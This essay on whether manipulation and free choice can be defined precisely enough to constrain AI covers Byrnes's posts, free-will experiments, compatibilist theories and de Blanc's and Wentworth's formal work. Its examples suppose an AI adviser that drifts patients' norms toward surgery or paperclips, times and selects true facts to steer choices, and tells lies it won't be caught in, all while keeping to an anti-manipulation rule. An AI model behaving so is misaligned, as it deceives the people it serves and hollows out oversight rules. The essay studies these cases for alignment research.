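Byrnes also observes that people who become good at predicting others mostly take full advantage of it and find a flattering name for what they are doing, as in the book title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI system might do the same. He imagines one that wants to follow people's norms and not manipulate them, but also wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. It could gradually shift the norms towards paperclips while thinking of each step as helpful counsel.

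A hospital adviser that favors operations could make a rule against manipulation nearly vacuous in a few years, without any change to its wording, by gradually shifting what patients accept. At first, patients accept that the adviser picks a good moment to talk to them. Once they are used to that, they don't mind that it leaves out discouraging facts, and soon a doctor who lists the drawbacks seems unkind to them. In every annual survey, patients approve of how the adviser speaks to them, and it obeys the rule throughout.

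Byrnes notes that people should ideally judge an influence beforehand, since anyone who has been brainwashed is happy about it afterwards. Judging it beforehand helps less against a gradual change than against a single large one, because the patients who judge the third step in advance have already been through the first two.

In a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes returns to the question of whether the desire to follow norms would hold out. He wants to combine two human drives in a machine. One is sympathy, which by itself might lead it to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. The other is the wish for approval, which in people grows into pride in being honest and respecting what others want. He sets out his doubts as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that Byrnes usually refrains from lying because he imagines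 being caught, and that a vastly more capable machine could find lies it couldn't imagine being caught in. The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a favourite cartoon character, and this doesn't lead them to try to brainwash the character.

He conceded to a reader of the first post that a machine with such pride might notice that it was gradually changing people's culture and count this against its plan, but he didn't know how likely that was.

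### Replies to Byrnes

Several readers thought Byrnes had given up more than he needed to. One described deception without mentioning the will. In that description, H and A each have preferences. A tells H falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give H false beliefs, and H acts on those beliefs in a way that serves A. The description still applies when A's forecasts improve, and "predictably" becomes easier to establish. Byrnes answered that a particular example need not involve free will, but that a lifetime of thinking in those terms has shaped the concept. He gave his account of the intuitions mainly to make people less sure that a precise concept must exist. Everyone can be confident that "sock" refers to something real, even without a definition, but he thinks nobody is entitled to that confidence about "manipulation".

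The reader's description would still cover many cases, including an adviser that makes a false claim about the tablets. It probably also covers one that selects facts to favour the operation, since the patient ends up with a false idea of how the two treatments compare. But it does not cover the adviser that waits until Thursday and tells her why, because she then believes nothing false.

Another reader defended the idea of wanting. In control theory, a system controls for a quantity if it acts to reduce the difference between that quantity and a target. By this definition, a patient can want to go on walking without any uncaused cause inside her. She exercises, takes tablets or has an operation, depending on which will keep her walking. Byrnes agreed that precise notions like this exist and overlap with the ordinary one. But he thinks an everyday concept can be an incoherent bundle of associations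 even if a well-defined concept captures many of them, and he sees no point in arguing about whether the first was "really" the second all along. He notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended free will in a deterministic world in 1984, then wrote in a 2015 preface that perhaps he should have abandoned the term. The reader still thought that concepts such as corrigibility are useful and coherent once somebody has rescued them.

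However, the idea of wanting that survives is too weak to protect the patient. A thermostat controls the temperature just as well after a stranger has turned the dial. Similarly, if the adviser made her want the operation above everything else, she would pursue it through every delay, and nothing in control theory would mark this as a problem. Byrnes makes the same objection to Vingean agency, which identifies an agent by its predictable ends and unpredictable means.

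Another suggestion, from a reader, handles the Thursday case better. Under this test, influence is counsel if the outcome depends on what the listener is like, and manipulation if the speaker would bring anybody to the same conclusion. The reader's example is an AI that wants pink ponies. It will find one argument for people who love horses and another for people who hate them, so an observer can predict where the conversation will end without knowing who is listening. An adviser that would get every patient to have surgery, choosing a different evening for each, fails this test. Better forecasting doesn't weaken the test, which concerns how the adviser chooses its words. But a good doctor will also try to convince every patient that smoking damages the lungs, and will try a different argument on the stubborn ones. The reader recognized that people given enough good advice may reach the same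 conclusions, and left open what exactly "depends on the listener" should mean.

One argument, if sound, shows that a precise concept of manipulation exists even though nobody has found it. Capable minds seem to solve a problem by dividing it into smaller ones. If the part working on one small problem could rewrite the other parts' goals, it would turn them all to its own problem, and the mind would never finish anything complicated. So a very capable mind must have some way to keep its parts from manipulating one another, and the same principle might apply to people.

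Byrnes illustrated this with a man who has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater before going out. The only quick method is a hot dryer, which will ruin it, so he "solves" the problem by no longer caring how he looks. People don't do this, and Byrnes's explanation is that the larger plan stays at the back of the man's mind, with no separate parts that need protecting from each other. The response was that people do get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Even if the argument succeeds, the parts of one mind serve a goal they already share. The patient is still working out what she wants, and her adviser may have a goal of its own, so it may not be able to work out how to treat her from a principle for keeping subgoals consistent with a larger goal.

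Another reader objected to Byrnes's starting point, arguing that the laws of physics may leave some events undetermined, in which case unpredictability could be a real property of people. Byrnes had already replied to this in a footnote to earlier work. The clicks of a Geiger counter are physically unpredictable but seem mechanical, while Homer Simpson in a repeat episode seems alive but will do exactly what he did last time. So the feeling that something is alive and free is a poor guide to whether it is predictable. But that doesn't mean people stop calling a choice free when they learn that someone could have predicted it, and psychologists and philosophers have asked people whether they do.

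### Experiments on what people call free

In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) asked people to suppose that a supercomputer could predict the future with perfect accuracy from the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. In March 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it predicts that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6 pm on 26 January 2195, and he does. In response, 76% said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and 83% considered him morally responsible. The researchers also used two other descriptions of determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Typically between 65% and 85% of participants said that the people in these stories acted freely and were responsible. The survey article *Experimental Philosophy and the Compatibility of Free Will and Determinism* reports 395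 participants.

*Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2006) uses such results to challenge the claim that most people naturally see determinism as a threat to free will. Three-quarters of the people asked called Jeremy's choice free, even though it was settled before he was born. This also casts doubt on Byrnes's claim that a deterministic explanation of someone's wants feels as if it completely undermines their freedom.

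The students may not have taken in the story. Why Evolution Is True's *Another paper on folk intuitions about free will* (2014) points out that a "yes" answer fits two different beliefs. Some students may have thought that a determined choice can be free, while others may have kept picturing a will that could have done otherwise, despite the story. Only the first group contradicts Byrnes, because the second has the picture he describes.

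Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, found that whether people think someone can be responsible in a deterministic universe depends on how the question is put. As Kimbrough describes the experiment, participants read about Universe A, where past events completely cause everything that happens, and Universe B, where human decisions don't have to happen as they do. Ninety per cent thought that B was more like our own. The researchers then randomly split the participants into two groups. One group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and kills his family in order to be with his secretary, and 72% of them held him fully responsible. The other group was asked whether anybody in Universe A could be fully responsible for what he does, and most said no. Knobe has acknowledged that the two groups' answers contradict each other.

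One explanation is that a vivid crime makes people angry and distorts their judgement. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Does the average person believe in determinism, free will, and moral responsibility?* (2014), Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues noticed that the studies in which people accept determinism tend to use concrete cases, such as murders and bank robberies. Anger probably isn't the full explanation, because Nahmias and colleagues also gave Jeremy actions that weren't crimes and got similar results. The two experiments are also hard to compare directly because Nichols and Knobe asked about responsibility, not free will, and a person might blame Bill without thinking that he acted freely.

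Later work has not settled the matter. *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* cites nine studies as evidence that most people think determinism rules out free will and seven as evidence that they don't. As its title suggests, some of the disagreement may arise because participants misunderstand determinism. They may, for instance, take it to mean that Jeremy's own thoughts had no effect on what he did. Sam Murray reported in a 2025 discussion on The Experimental Philosophy Blog (*Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*) that he, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis had found that participants tend to answer questions about determinism inconsistently.

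Byrnes describes the picture of the Active Self as somewhat specific to mainstream Western culture. Nichols (2011), in *Experimental philosophy and the problem of free will*, reports that people in diverse cultures tend to reject determinism about human action but have conflicting views on what determinism would mean for responsibility. So one piece of the picture seems more widespread than Byrnes suggests. But a person can deny that decisions are determined without believing that they have no causes, so this is only weak evidence that the rest of the picture is widespread too.

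*On the Very Concept of Free Will* (May, 2014) proposes that the inconsistency lies in the concept itself. A free choice seems to need real options, which determinism appears to remove. It also seems to need protection from luck, so that deliberating reliably leads to acting, and determinism appears to provide that. May's survey varied these two requirements separately. In the stories about a woman who steals a necklace, the universe is re-created many times, and she either does the same thing each time or may not. In some versions she decides in the normal way, and in others brainwashing has given her a powerful urge to steal. Brainwashing is an awkward way to remove the link between deliberating and acting, since people may object to it simply because somebody did it to her.

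A developer would most like to measure that objection, but the supercomputer case can't help her, because the computer only predicts the robbery and Jeremy doesn't know about the computer. His decision traces back to the state of the world before his birth and not to anyone else's will, so by Byrnes's own definition nobody has manipulated him. The result therefore counts against what Byrnes says about free will but has little bearing on his account of manipulation. A closer test would have the computer talk to Jeremy on his way to the bank and choose one of two true remarks because it knew that remark would send him inside.

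Still, the experiments weaken the argument that accurate prediction would end free choice. When people consider one person making one decision, most seem willing to call it free even if a machine foresaw it. An adviser that learned the concept from cases like these could keep using it as its forecasts improved. But the developer can't assume that people will answer the same way however she frames the question. They may say yes when she asks whether a particular patient made her own decision on Thursday, but no when she asks whether patients can decide freely if a machine foresees everything they do. An adviser trained on both sets of answers would learn inconsistent judgments about free choice.

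### When people don't know what to want

Byrnes ends by saying that if the wish to avoid manipulation belongs to a false picture of people, he isn't sure why he should want machines to have it, or why he should have it himself. He cites "Ontological Crisis in Humans", a 2012 post by Wei Dai that raised the same difficulty about human values in general.

Wei Dai describes a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its goal is defined in terms of the everyday objects, people and pets in its world model. Then a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The goal no longer applies to anything in the model, and the robot crashes.

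People's models are like the robot's first one. They treat the self, other people and inert matter as basic, and represent a person's pain almost as if it were a label attached to her. Wei Dai points out that people don't break down when they learn physics, because they keep the old model and use the new formulas only where those are useful. Byrnes's NASA employee does this with the moon. Wei Dai considers this arrangement clever, but doubts it would still work in a future where people copy or merge their minds.

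He looked for examples of people who had come through such a crisis, and the best known was losing one's faith in God. He thought it too mild to count, since someone who stops believing in God can keep much the same picture of herself, other people and matter. Giving up the uncaused self would change how she sees both herself and other people. He also thought it possible that no principled translation from the old values to the new model exists, because evolution built the old model piecemeal and nothing in that process ensured there would be one. But he suggested that a general method for moving between ontologies might solve many ethical problems at once.

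Some readers did not think there was a crisis. One remarked that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made them harder to eat, and another that people deal with abortion and the treatment of animals without their concepts collapsing. This is a fair reply about copied minds, which nobody has to deal with yet, but it is less reassuring about the adviser, which only has to forecast one ordinary patient.

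This would be a harder problem than the one Armstrong describes. The Yugoslav in his example had to decide which of his loyalties came first, but he knew what he was loyal to. A patient who learns how the adviser works may be certain that she doesn't want it to manipulate her, without knowing what she wants it to do instead.

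## The case for defining free choice without an uncaused will

This patient could go on caring about her freedom and ask what it turned out to consist of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, makes this suggestion about values in general in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. A utility function scores how good each possible outcome is, and rescuing one means continuing to use it after learning what the valued things consist of. His rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X.

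His example is heat. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and then physicists found that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Somebody might conclude in despair that nothing had ever really been warm. Yudkowsky thinks this confuses the discovery that heat isn't a basic ingredient of the universe with the judgement that only basic ingredients are worth caring about. That judgement is odd, since nobody had reason to expect the universe to match the brain's picture of it.

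Consistency can't settle the matter, because a person who stopped caring about warmth would be consistent, and so would one who cared about moving particles the way she used to care about warmth. Neither would want to become the other. Yudkowsky therefore appeals to people who are still undecided and asks whether it seems sensible to end up valuing nothing. Byrnes is one of these people, since he isn't sure why he should still want to avoid manipulating others.

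Heat looks easy to rescue because it has one obvious counterpart in physics. Yudkowsky admits that other cases are harder. If people had valued the heat of a fire and the heat of a chilli pepper as one thing, they would discover that the two are physically different and have to decide whether to keep valuing both. In Armstrong's terms, the mixed concept has more than one natural refactoring. Free choice is probably more like this mixed concept than like ordinary heat.

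The patient also has to decide how much of her old view to keep. Someone who believed that warmth was a fluid called caloric, and came to value the fluid, should go back to her liking for warmth and start again from there, rather than look for the thing most like caloric, which might be electricity. But this works only for theories that rest on a factual mistake. People have nothing earlier to go back to when a feeling is innate, so they have to fit it to the facts as best they can. The patient can drop the uncaused self if it is a theory, but if it is simply how brains picture people, as Byrnes mostly thinks, she will have to extend it to fit the facts.

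Dropping a false theory can also lead people to drop good values that came from it. Yudkowsky notes that people may have come to believe in equal rights partly because they thought God had created all souls equal. Respect for a patient's consent may likewise come partly from belief in an uncaused self and still be worth keeping.

He tests whether a rescue is good by imagining people who grew up with the true picture and were never told it was alarming. Children who had always known that decisions have causes would presumably still learn to tell the nephew from the doctor. The test is less helpful with the adviser. Children who grew up with machines that chose the best evening to tell them things might see nothing wrong with it, but those machines would have helped shape their sense of right and wrong.

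### Endorsed desires and responsiveness to reasons

Philosophers were attempting this rescue long before Yudkowsky named it. Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if determinism is true, and many of the people in the surveys seemed to agree when asked about a particular man. Harry Frankfurt began by attacking the idea that a free person must be able to do otherwise. *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (McKenna 2014) retells Frankfurt's 1969 example. Black wants Smith dead and has secretly arranged to take control of Jones if Jones wavers in his own plan to shoot Smith. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons without wavering, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems free and responsible.

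An adviser could be in Black's position. Suppose it predicts that a patient will choose the operation unprompted, so it stays silent, though it had prepared a speech to change her mind if she leaned towards the tablets. If Frankfurt is right, her choice is free. The hospital should still worry that the adviser was ready to steer her, and a rule that protects only the freedom of her actual choice would not address this.

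Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a person has free will when the desire that moves her to act is the one she wants to be moved by. He called this wish to be moved by a particular desire a second-order volition. In passages quoted in notes from Pomona College, he says that an addict who hates his addiction can sensibly say that the force moving him isn't his own. As lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame (2009) point out, this account makes free will compatible with determinism. It also implies that a patient who goes into surgery out of panic, and wishes panic weren't what moved her, isn't choosing freely, while a patient who goes because she wants to walk again, and is content for that wish to decide the matter, is choosing freely.

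But the adviser can shape the second kind of desire too. It can choose words that make her want the operation, then words that make her glad to want it. Under the rule, she is unfree if the adviser does only the first and free if it does both, so the rule rewards more thorough interference. If every conversation the adviser can plan ends with her endorsing what she wants, the rule excludes none of them.

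According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, Frankfurt later added the requirement that a person back her desire wholeheartedly, which excludes an addict who has drearily given up the struggle. Robert Kane objects with the example of Walden Two, the community in B. F. Skinner's novel of that name. Its founder calls it the freest place on earth, and its residents back their desires wholeheartedly, but he has had them conditioned since childhood to want only what they can have.

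Frankfurt accepted the consequence. He wrote in 2002 that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character, and that she would then be responsible for what she did with it. Everyone is shaped by circumstances nobody controls, and he thought it made no difference whether the causes were natural forces or another person's designs. Her responsibility doesn't excuse the manipulator. A developer could accept Frankfurt's view and still forbid the adviser to manipulate people this way, but would have to base the prohibition on something other than his account of free will.

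John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look instead at the process by which a person decides. It must respond to reasons, meaning that in some other situations where she had sufficient reason to choose differently, the same process would have led her to do so. A patient meets this condition if she would refuse the operation on learning that it killed one patient in ten, but not if her terror of hospitals would keep her at home whatever anybody told her. Fischer and Ravizza treat ignorance separately, so this condition isn't meant to identify choices based on lies.

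An adviser that steers someone with true facts has no need to damage her ability to respond to reasons. It depends on that ability, because the more reliably she responds, the better it can predict how each reason will affect her. Responding to reasons protects her from a craving that no argument could change, but gives her little protection from a system that chooses which arguments she encounters and when.

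Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process be her own, which roughly means that she has come to see herself as answerable for what it produces. But Pereboom notes in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that they acknowledge a manipulator could also cause her to see herself this way.

### Asking where a desire came from

Frankfurt's conditions concern only what a person is like at the moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such properties to weight, which does not depend on how a thing came to have it. Whether a dollar bill is genuine does depend on its origin, so even a perfect copy is a forgery. On historical accounts, it also matters how a person came to have their desires.

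Alfred Mele argues for this with a story about two philosophers. One has come over the years to value hard work above nearly everything else. Her colleague was easy-going until brainwashers hired by the dean gave her the same values overnight. Both now work all day and heartily approve of doing so. Mele thinks only the first is autonomous in this respect, because the brainwashing bypassed her colleague's ability to control her own mental life and left her with values she can't shed.

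In John Christman's account, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. She must also be free of anything, such as hypnosis, that prevents her from reflecting properly on that development.

The adviser that waits until Thursday seems to pass Mele's test. She heard a true statement, thought about it and made up her mind, so nothing bypassed her. The adviser would fail only if its choice of evening counted as bypassing. But it chooses all its other words, and its silences, with the same foresight. If such foresight makes a desire's history unacceptable, every desire she forms in the adviser's care fails the test, and the rule is as impossible to satisfy as the earlier one about foresight.

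Dismissing the adviser wouldn't solve the problem either, if the complaint is merely that her desires have causes she didn't choose. Most of the desires she had before meeting the adviser came from her parents, her teachers and luck. A historical account therefore has to include a view about which causes are acceptable. Mele's answer relies on the difference between engaging someone's abilities and bypassing them. That difference is clear for brainwashing but much less clear for timing.

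Christman more or less lets the patient decide whether an influence was acceptable. It was if she wouldn't mind hearing "I waited for your friend's call", and it wasn't if she would be furious. This test separates the adviser's acceptable options from the unacceptable ones, and it allows different patients to give different answers. Its weakness is that an adviser could gradually shift the standards she judges by, as Byrnes fears, without ever impairing her reasoning. Christman could also require her to have examined those standards, but the inquiry would eventually reach her early childhood, when she had no standards to examine anything with.

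### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom thinks that no account of acceptable causes will save compatibilism. He describes four versions of a murder. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons and meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed. He endorses his desire to kill her, his deliberation responds to reasons, he isn't acting out of character, no irresistible urge drives him, and he can often control himself for moral reasons.

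In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about killing her. They know that this will make his reasoning more selfish and that he will then decide to kill her. In Case 2, neuroscientists created him and programmed him from the start to reason this way, but can't control him directly afterwards. In Case 3, his family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to prevent it. In Case 4, he had an ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true.

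Pereboom's intuition is that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, meaning that Plum doesn't deserve blame simply for having done what he did. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between each case and the next. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4, and neither is anyone else whose actions have deterministic causes.

Unlike the story of Jeremy and the bank, Case 1 has a predictor that intervenes. To show that Plum still responds to reasons, Pereboom supposes that the neuroscientists calculate the least selfishness that will produce the murder on this occasion, which is 15 units, and induce exactly that much. If Plum had just heard of a bigger pay rise than he expected, the murder would have required 16 units, so he would not have committed it. An adviser would do much the same if it worked out the smallest hint that would lead a patient to choose surgery and gave her only that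 hint.

If the argument succeeds and determinism is true, no patient has the freedom Pereboom writes about, and no adviser can preserve it. Byrnes reached a similar result by explaining where the idea of freedom comes from. Pereboom's argument relies only on the reader's reaction to Case 1 and the claim that like cases deserve like treatment.

However, his subject is what people deserve, and a patient's decision about her hip can be her own even if she deserves no praise or blame for it. Pereboom gives up that kind of desert but keeps much else. For example, he thinks that if determinism leaves people no alternatives, it is unfair to say that a man ought to have done what he could not do, but one can still tell an abusive husband that he ought to stop, as a recommendation that may help him change. This is a rescue in Yudkowsky's sense, and a developer might try to rescue free choice in a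 similar way.

### Whether the four cases are alike

Many compatibilists reply that the cases differ. In the original version of Case 1, the neuroscientists produced every one of Plum's mental states from moment to moment, and critics doubted that this left any agent who could be responsible. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) similarly argues that direct manipulation removes intentional agency itself. In *The Soft-line Solution*, Demetriou also attacks the argument by distinguishing between readings of the cases.

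Pereboom introduced the single button to answer the worry that Plum is no longer an agent once he is manipulated. People behave worse after disappointing news and judge others more harshly when there is a bad smell in the room, but we still consider them agents. He argues that Plum can likewise remain an agent after a brief push towards selfishness.

Eddy Nahmias raised a subtler difference. Readers of Case 1 probably assume that if Plum had been kinder, the neuroscientists would have turned up the machine. In Case 4 nothing would have offset his kindness, and he might have spared her. Pereboom responds by specifying that the machine can't produce more than 15 units and that the neuroscientists have no other method.

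That may be a good answer in a debate about determinism, but Nahmias's point helps a developer more than it hurts Pereboom. She has to distinguish an adviser that is set on getting patients to choose surgery from ordinary good and bad luck, which doesn't require showing that people in a determined world are free. Unlike luck, such an adviser tries a different argument because the last one failed. She can test for this by giving the adviser simulated patients who resist and checking whether it keeps looking for something that will change their minds.

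Some philosophers think that Plum escapes blame in Case 1 because somebody intended the result, but an example from Mele makes this hard to believe. The goddess Diana wants something to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the state of the universe, so she creates a fertilised egg that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do it without any further interference from her. Ernie's life could match in every detail the life of a man who began by accident, so if Diana's plan makes Ernie unfree, his freedom depends on something that left no trace in him. It seems easier to say that Diana may have done wrong and that Ernie is as free as the other man.

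Michael McKenna advises compatibilists not to rely on differences between the cases, because an opponent can usually repair the example. He accepts that all four Plums are alike, but starts with Case 4 and works back to Case 1. Plum in Case 4 can feel remorse or pride, grew up as other people do, and takes part in moral life like anyone else. Someone undecided about determinism should therefore say it isn't clear that he lacks responsibility. Since nothing relevant changes between the cases, it isn't clear in Case 1 either. This position is weaker than Frankfurt's, because McKenna doesn't claim to have shown that Plum is responsible.

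Pereboom replied that an undecided person should use a clear case to settle an unclear one, and he finds Case 1 clearer. McKenna grants that Case 1 should move such a person some way towards Pereboom's view, but he thinks real lives should move them back. He describes Ann, whose parent died slowly when she was a child. She learned from this that life is not to be squandered, and she regards this history as a source of her freedom. Pereboom concedes that most people would call Ann free and responsible, and that this counts against his view. He also says that a compatibilist who doesn't share his reaction to Case 1 isn't being irrational.

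I think nobody has won this argument, and the developer can't wait for a winner.

Ann's case also differs from the patient's in that nobody made her parent ill to improve her character. McKenna mentions this and treats the case as otherwise the same. He may be right that it makes no difference to whether Ann is free. But if somebody had done it, the wrong would have been enormous, however free she was afterwards. So a developer who accepts McKenna's view of free choice still has to define undue influence, and the definition has to cover the adviser's conduct as well as the state it leaves the patient in.

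### What makes an influence manipulative

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The adviser that waits until Thursday and conceals its reason seems to fit this definition, if being easily cheered by a friend's recovery counts as a weakness. If the adviser tells her why it waited, its influence is no longer covert in any ordinary sense.

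It is harder to say how much the adviser must tell her. It has a forecast for every sentence, including its admission that it waited. If it must reveal the predicted effect of everything it says, it can never finish, because each disclosure requires another. But if it only has to post a notice at the start of the conversation, it can then influence her however it likes. A workable rule would have to pick out the facts about its methods that a patient would want to know, which raises Christman's question again.

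The legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead calls an influence on people manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage their ability to reflect and deliberate. This definition covers an adviser that frightens a patient with a picture of a wheelchair, but it doesn't obviously cover one that gives her an hour of good arguments after predicting what she will conclude from thinking them over. It limits the means of persuasion but still lets whoever selects the arguments choose the conclusion they lead to.

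On Noggle's account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on what the influencer is trying to put into the other person's mind. In an early version, he compared beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings, and described manipulation as an attempt to move one of them away from its ideal. Someone who lies is trying to create a false belief, and someone who guilt-trips is trying to create more guilt than the situation deserves. Better forecasts don't weaken this test, because a false belief is equally false whether or not anyone predicted it.

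In the Thursday case, the patient was thinking on Monday of the year her father spent in bed, and on Thursday of her friend's recovery. If Monday's fear was excessive, the adviser waited for her to see the matter more clearly, but if Thursday's hope was excessive, it took advantage of her. The developer can't apply the test without a view about how much weight each memory deserves. Noggle also measures the ideal by the influencer's standards, so an adviser that sincerely believed all reluctance about surgery was mistaken could correct every patient without manipulating anyone. Using the patient's standards avoids this problem only as long as the adviser doesn't change them.

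### Whether a machine without intentions can manipulate

On Noggle's account, manipulation requires an intention, so an adviser with no intentions can't break a rule against manipulation, however it behaves. The obvious fix is to drop this requirement and count any influence that bypasses a person's reasoning as manipulation.

Cardiff University's post *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives a counterexample in which somebody triggers a sudden desire in Daniel to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. This bypasses his reasoning, but it isn't manipulation. The post summarises work by Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) in *Manipulative Machines*. They tentatively favour changing the concept of manipulation to make better sense of machines, and hope for a version that doesn't require intentions, includes recommendation algorithms and leaves out cases like Daniel's.

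Klenk proposes another account in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*. He distinguishes manipulated behaviour from manipulative behaviour, and argues that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. Technology can enable injustice, so it can manipulate people without intending anything. Suppose a hospital earns more from operations and trains its adviser accordingly, and a patient has surgery as a result. If that arrangement is unjust to her, her choice can count as manipulated on Klenk's account whether or not the adviser has a mind. Better forecasts also don't make the account's standard impossible to meet, since foresight isn't itself an injustice. But people who disagree about whether a hospital may nudge patients towards the treatment it thinks best will also disagree about whether doing so manipulates them.

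A developer could also ask why the adviser behaves as it does. The person who upset Daniel may not have known what effect they were having, whereas training can preserve a habit because of its effect. If the adviser learned to wait for cheerful evenings because waiting led to more operations, it is steering patients towards surgery, whether or not it intends to. The same delay looks more like counsel if the adviser learned it because patients understood the figures better after speaking to a friend. But one reward may have encouraged both, as it would if the hospital scored the adviser on patients' satisfaction after surgery.

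## The case for a mathematical definition that carries across models

Each of these accounts of manipulation requires someone to judge what counts as a weakness, an excessive fear or an injustice. Some AI safety researchers hope for a mathematical definition that requires less judgement and applies in any accurate model of people. Temperature carries across models in this way. People measured it long before they knew that gases consist of molecules, and a physicist who could track every molecule in a room could still calculate it from their motion. If free choice were like that, the developer could define it once, and her adviser could identify the same thing in its more accurate model of patients.

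### Matching two models by their structure

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early proposal for carrying a goal from one model to another without defining anything in the goal. De Blanc considers an agent that adopts a new model when its utility function scores only the states of the old one. Armstrong takes his map from new situations to old ones as given, whereas de Blanc tries to calculate one from the two models.

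His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to another state with some probability, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. For each action x, the matrix T₀ˣ holds the old model's probabilities of moving between states, and A₀ holds the probability of each observation in each state. T₁ˣ and A₁ do the same for the new model. The agent's actions and senses are the same in both models.

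De Blanc looks for two maps. The first, φ, turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The second, φ⁻¹, goes the other way, though it need not be a true inverse. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which gives a new state the average score of the old states it might correspond to.

With good maps, either model can do the other's work. The agent should be able to translate its state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. He chooses the maps that minimise

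Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The last two terms follow his description in words. His printed formula has an extra map in each, which the sizes of the matrices don't allow.)

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five cells. De Blanc ran a search ten times from random starting points, and in the best result each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one. The second and fourth cells matched the old second and third, and the middle cell was split about evenly between those two old cells. The right-hand end therefore scores 1 and every other cell scores 0, as most people would expect.

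The result is less clear for a goal about the middle of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give the new second cell a score of 1 and the middle cell a score of 0.503. Armstrong wants a system to notice questions like whether the middle cell should count, but this method returns a score without warning that there is a question.

The method also relies entirely on what the agent can observe and what happens next, so it can't distinguish two old states that look alike and lead to the same things, however differently the programmer scored them. Suppose the adviser's old model had one state for patients who chose the operation themselves and another for patients whom somebody steered into it. If the steered patients regretted it more often, the map could use the regret to separate them. But a patient steered so skilfully that she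 never regrets it would then match the first state, and the adviser would score as well as if she had chosen freely. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and says he only wants to open the subject.

### Variables that other models must contain

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses the phrase "True Name" for a precise definition that stays reliable even when a powerful system optimises for it. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* largely describes Byrnes's unsuccessful search for the True Name of manipulation. Wentworth and David Lorell study the more general question of when one model's concepts are guaranteed to exist in another.

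In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with different models of the same world. Both give the same probabilities for two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but they may explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Alice wants to be certain that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whatever latent he uses. For this, her latent Λ must meet two conditions.

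Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, she can learn nothing more about one of the two things from the other. Redundancy means that she could work out Λ from either of them alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent in a gas at equilibrium. Any two well-separated portions of the gas give nearly the same reading, and once Alice knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing about the motions of the molecules in one portion from those in the other.

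The theorem applies when Alice and Bob agree about X₁ and X₂ and both of their latents satisfy mediation. Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. If it is natural, its value can be recovered from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and Bob's latent must also contain that value because it accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Conversely, Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice is guaranteed a translation only if she can recover her latent from each.

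Small errors in the theorem's conditions weaken its conclusion only to a limited extent. In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always reveals which side was more common in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's true bias would leave no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

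This version dates from September 2025. The online introduction to *Natural Latents* explains that an earlier paper used a looser kind of latent, which the observations determine only up to some randomness, and so gave less satisfying guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that a strict latent exists wherever a looser one does, but the proof had a faulty step. Lorell published a computer-checked replacement in August 2026. It initially allowed the strict latent's errors to be up to 1,771 times as large as the looser one's. The translation theorem doesn't depend on this result, though the result matters to anyone hoping to find strict latents in messy data.

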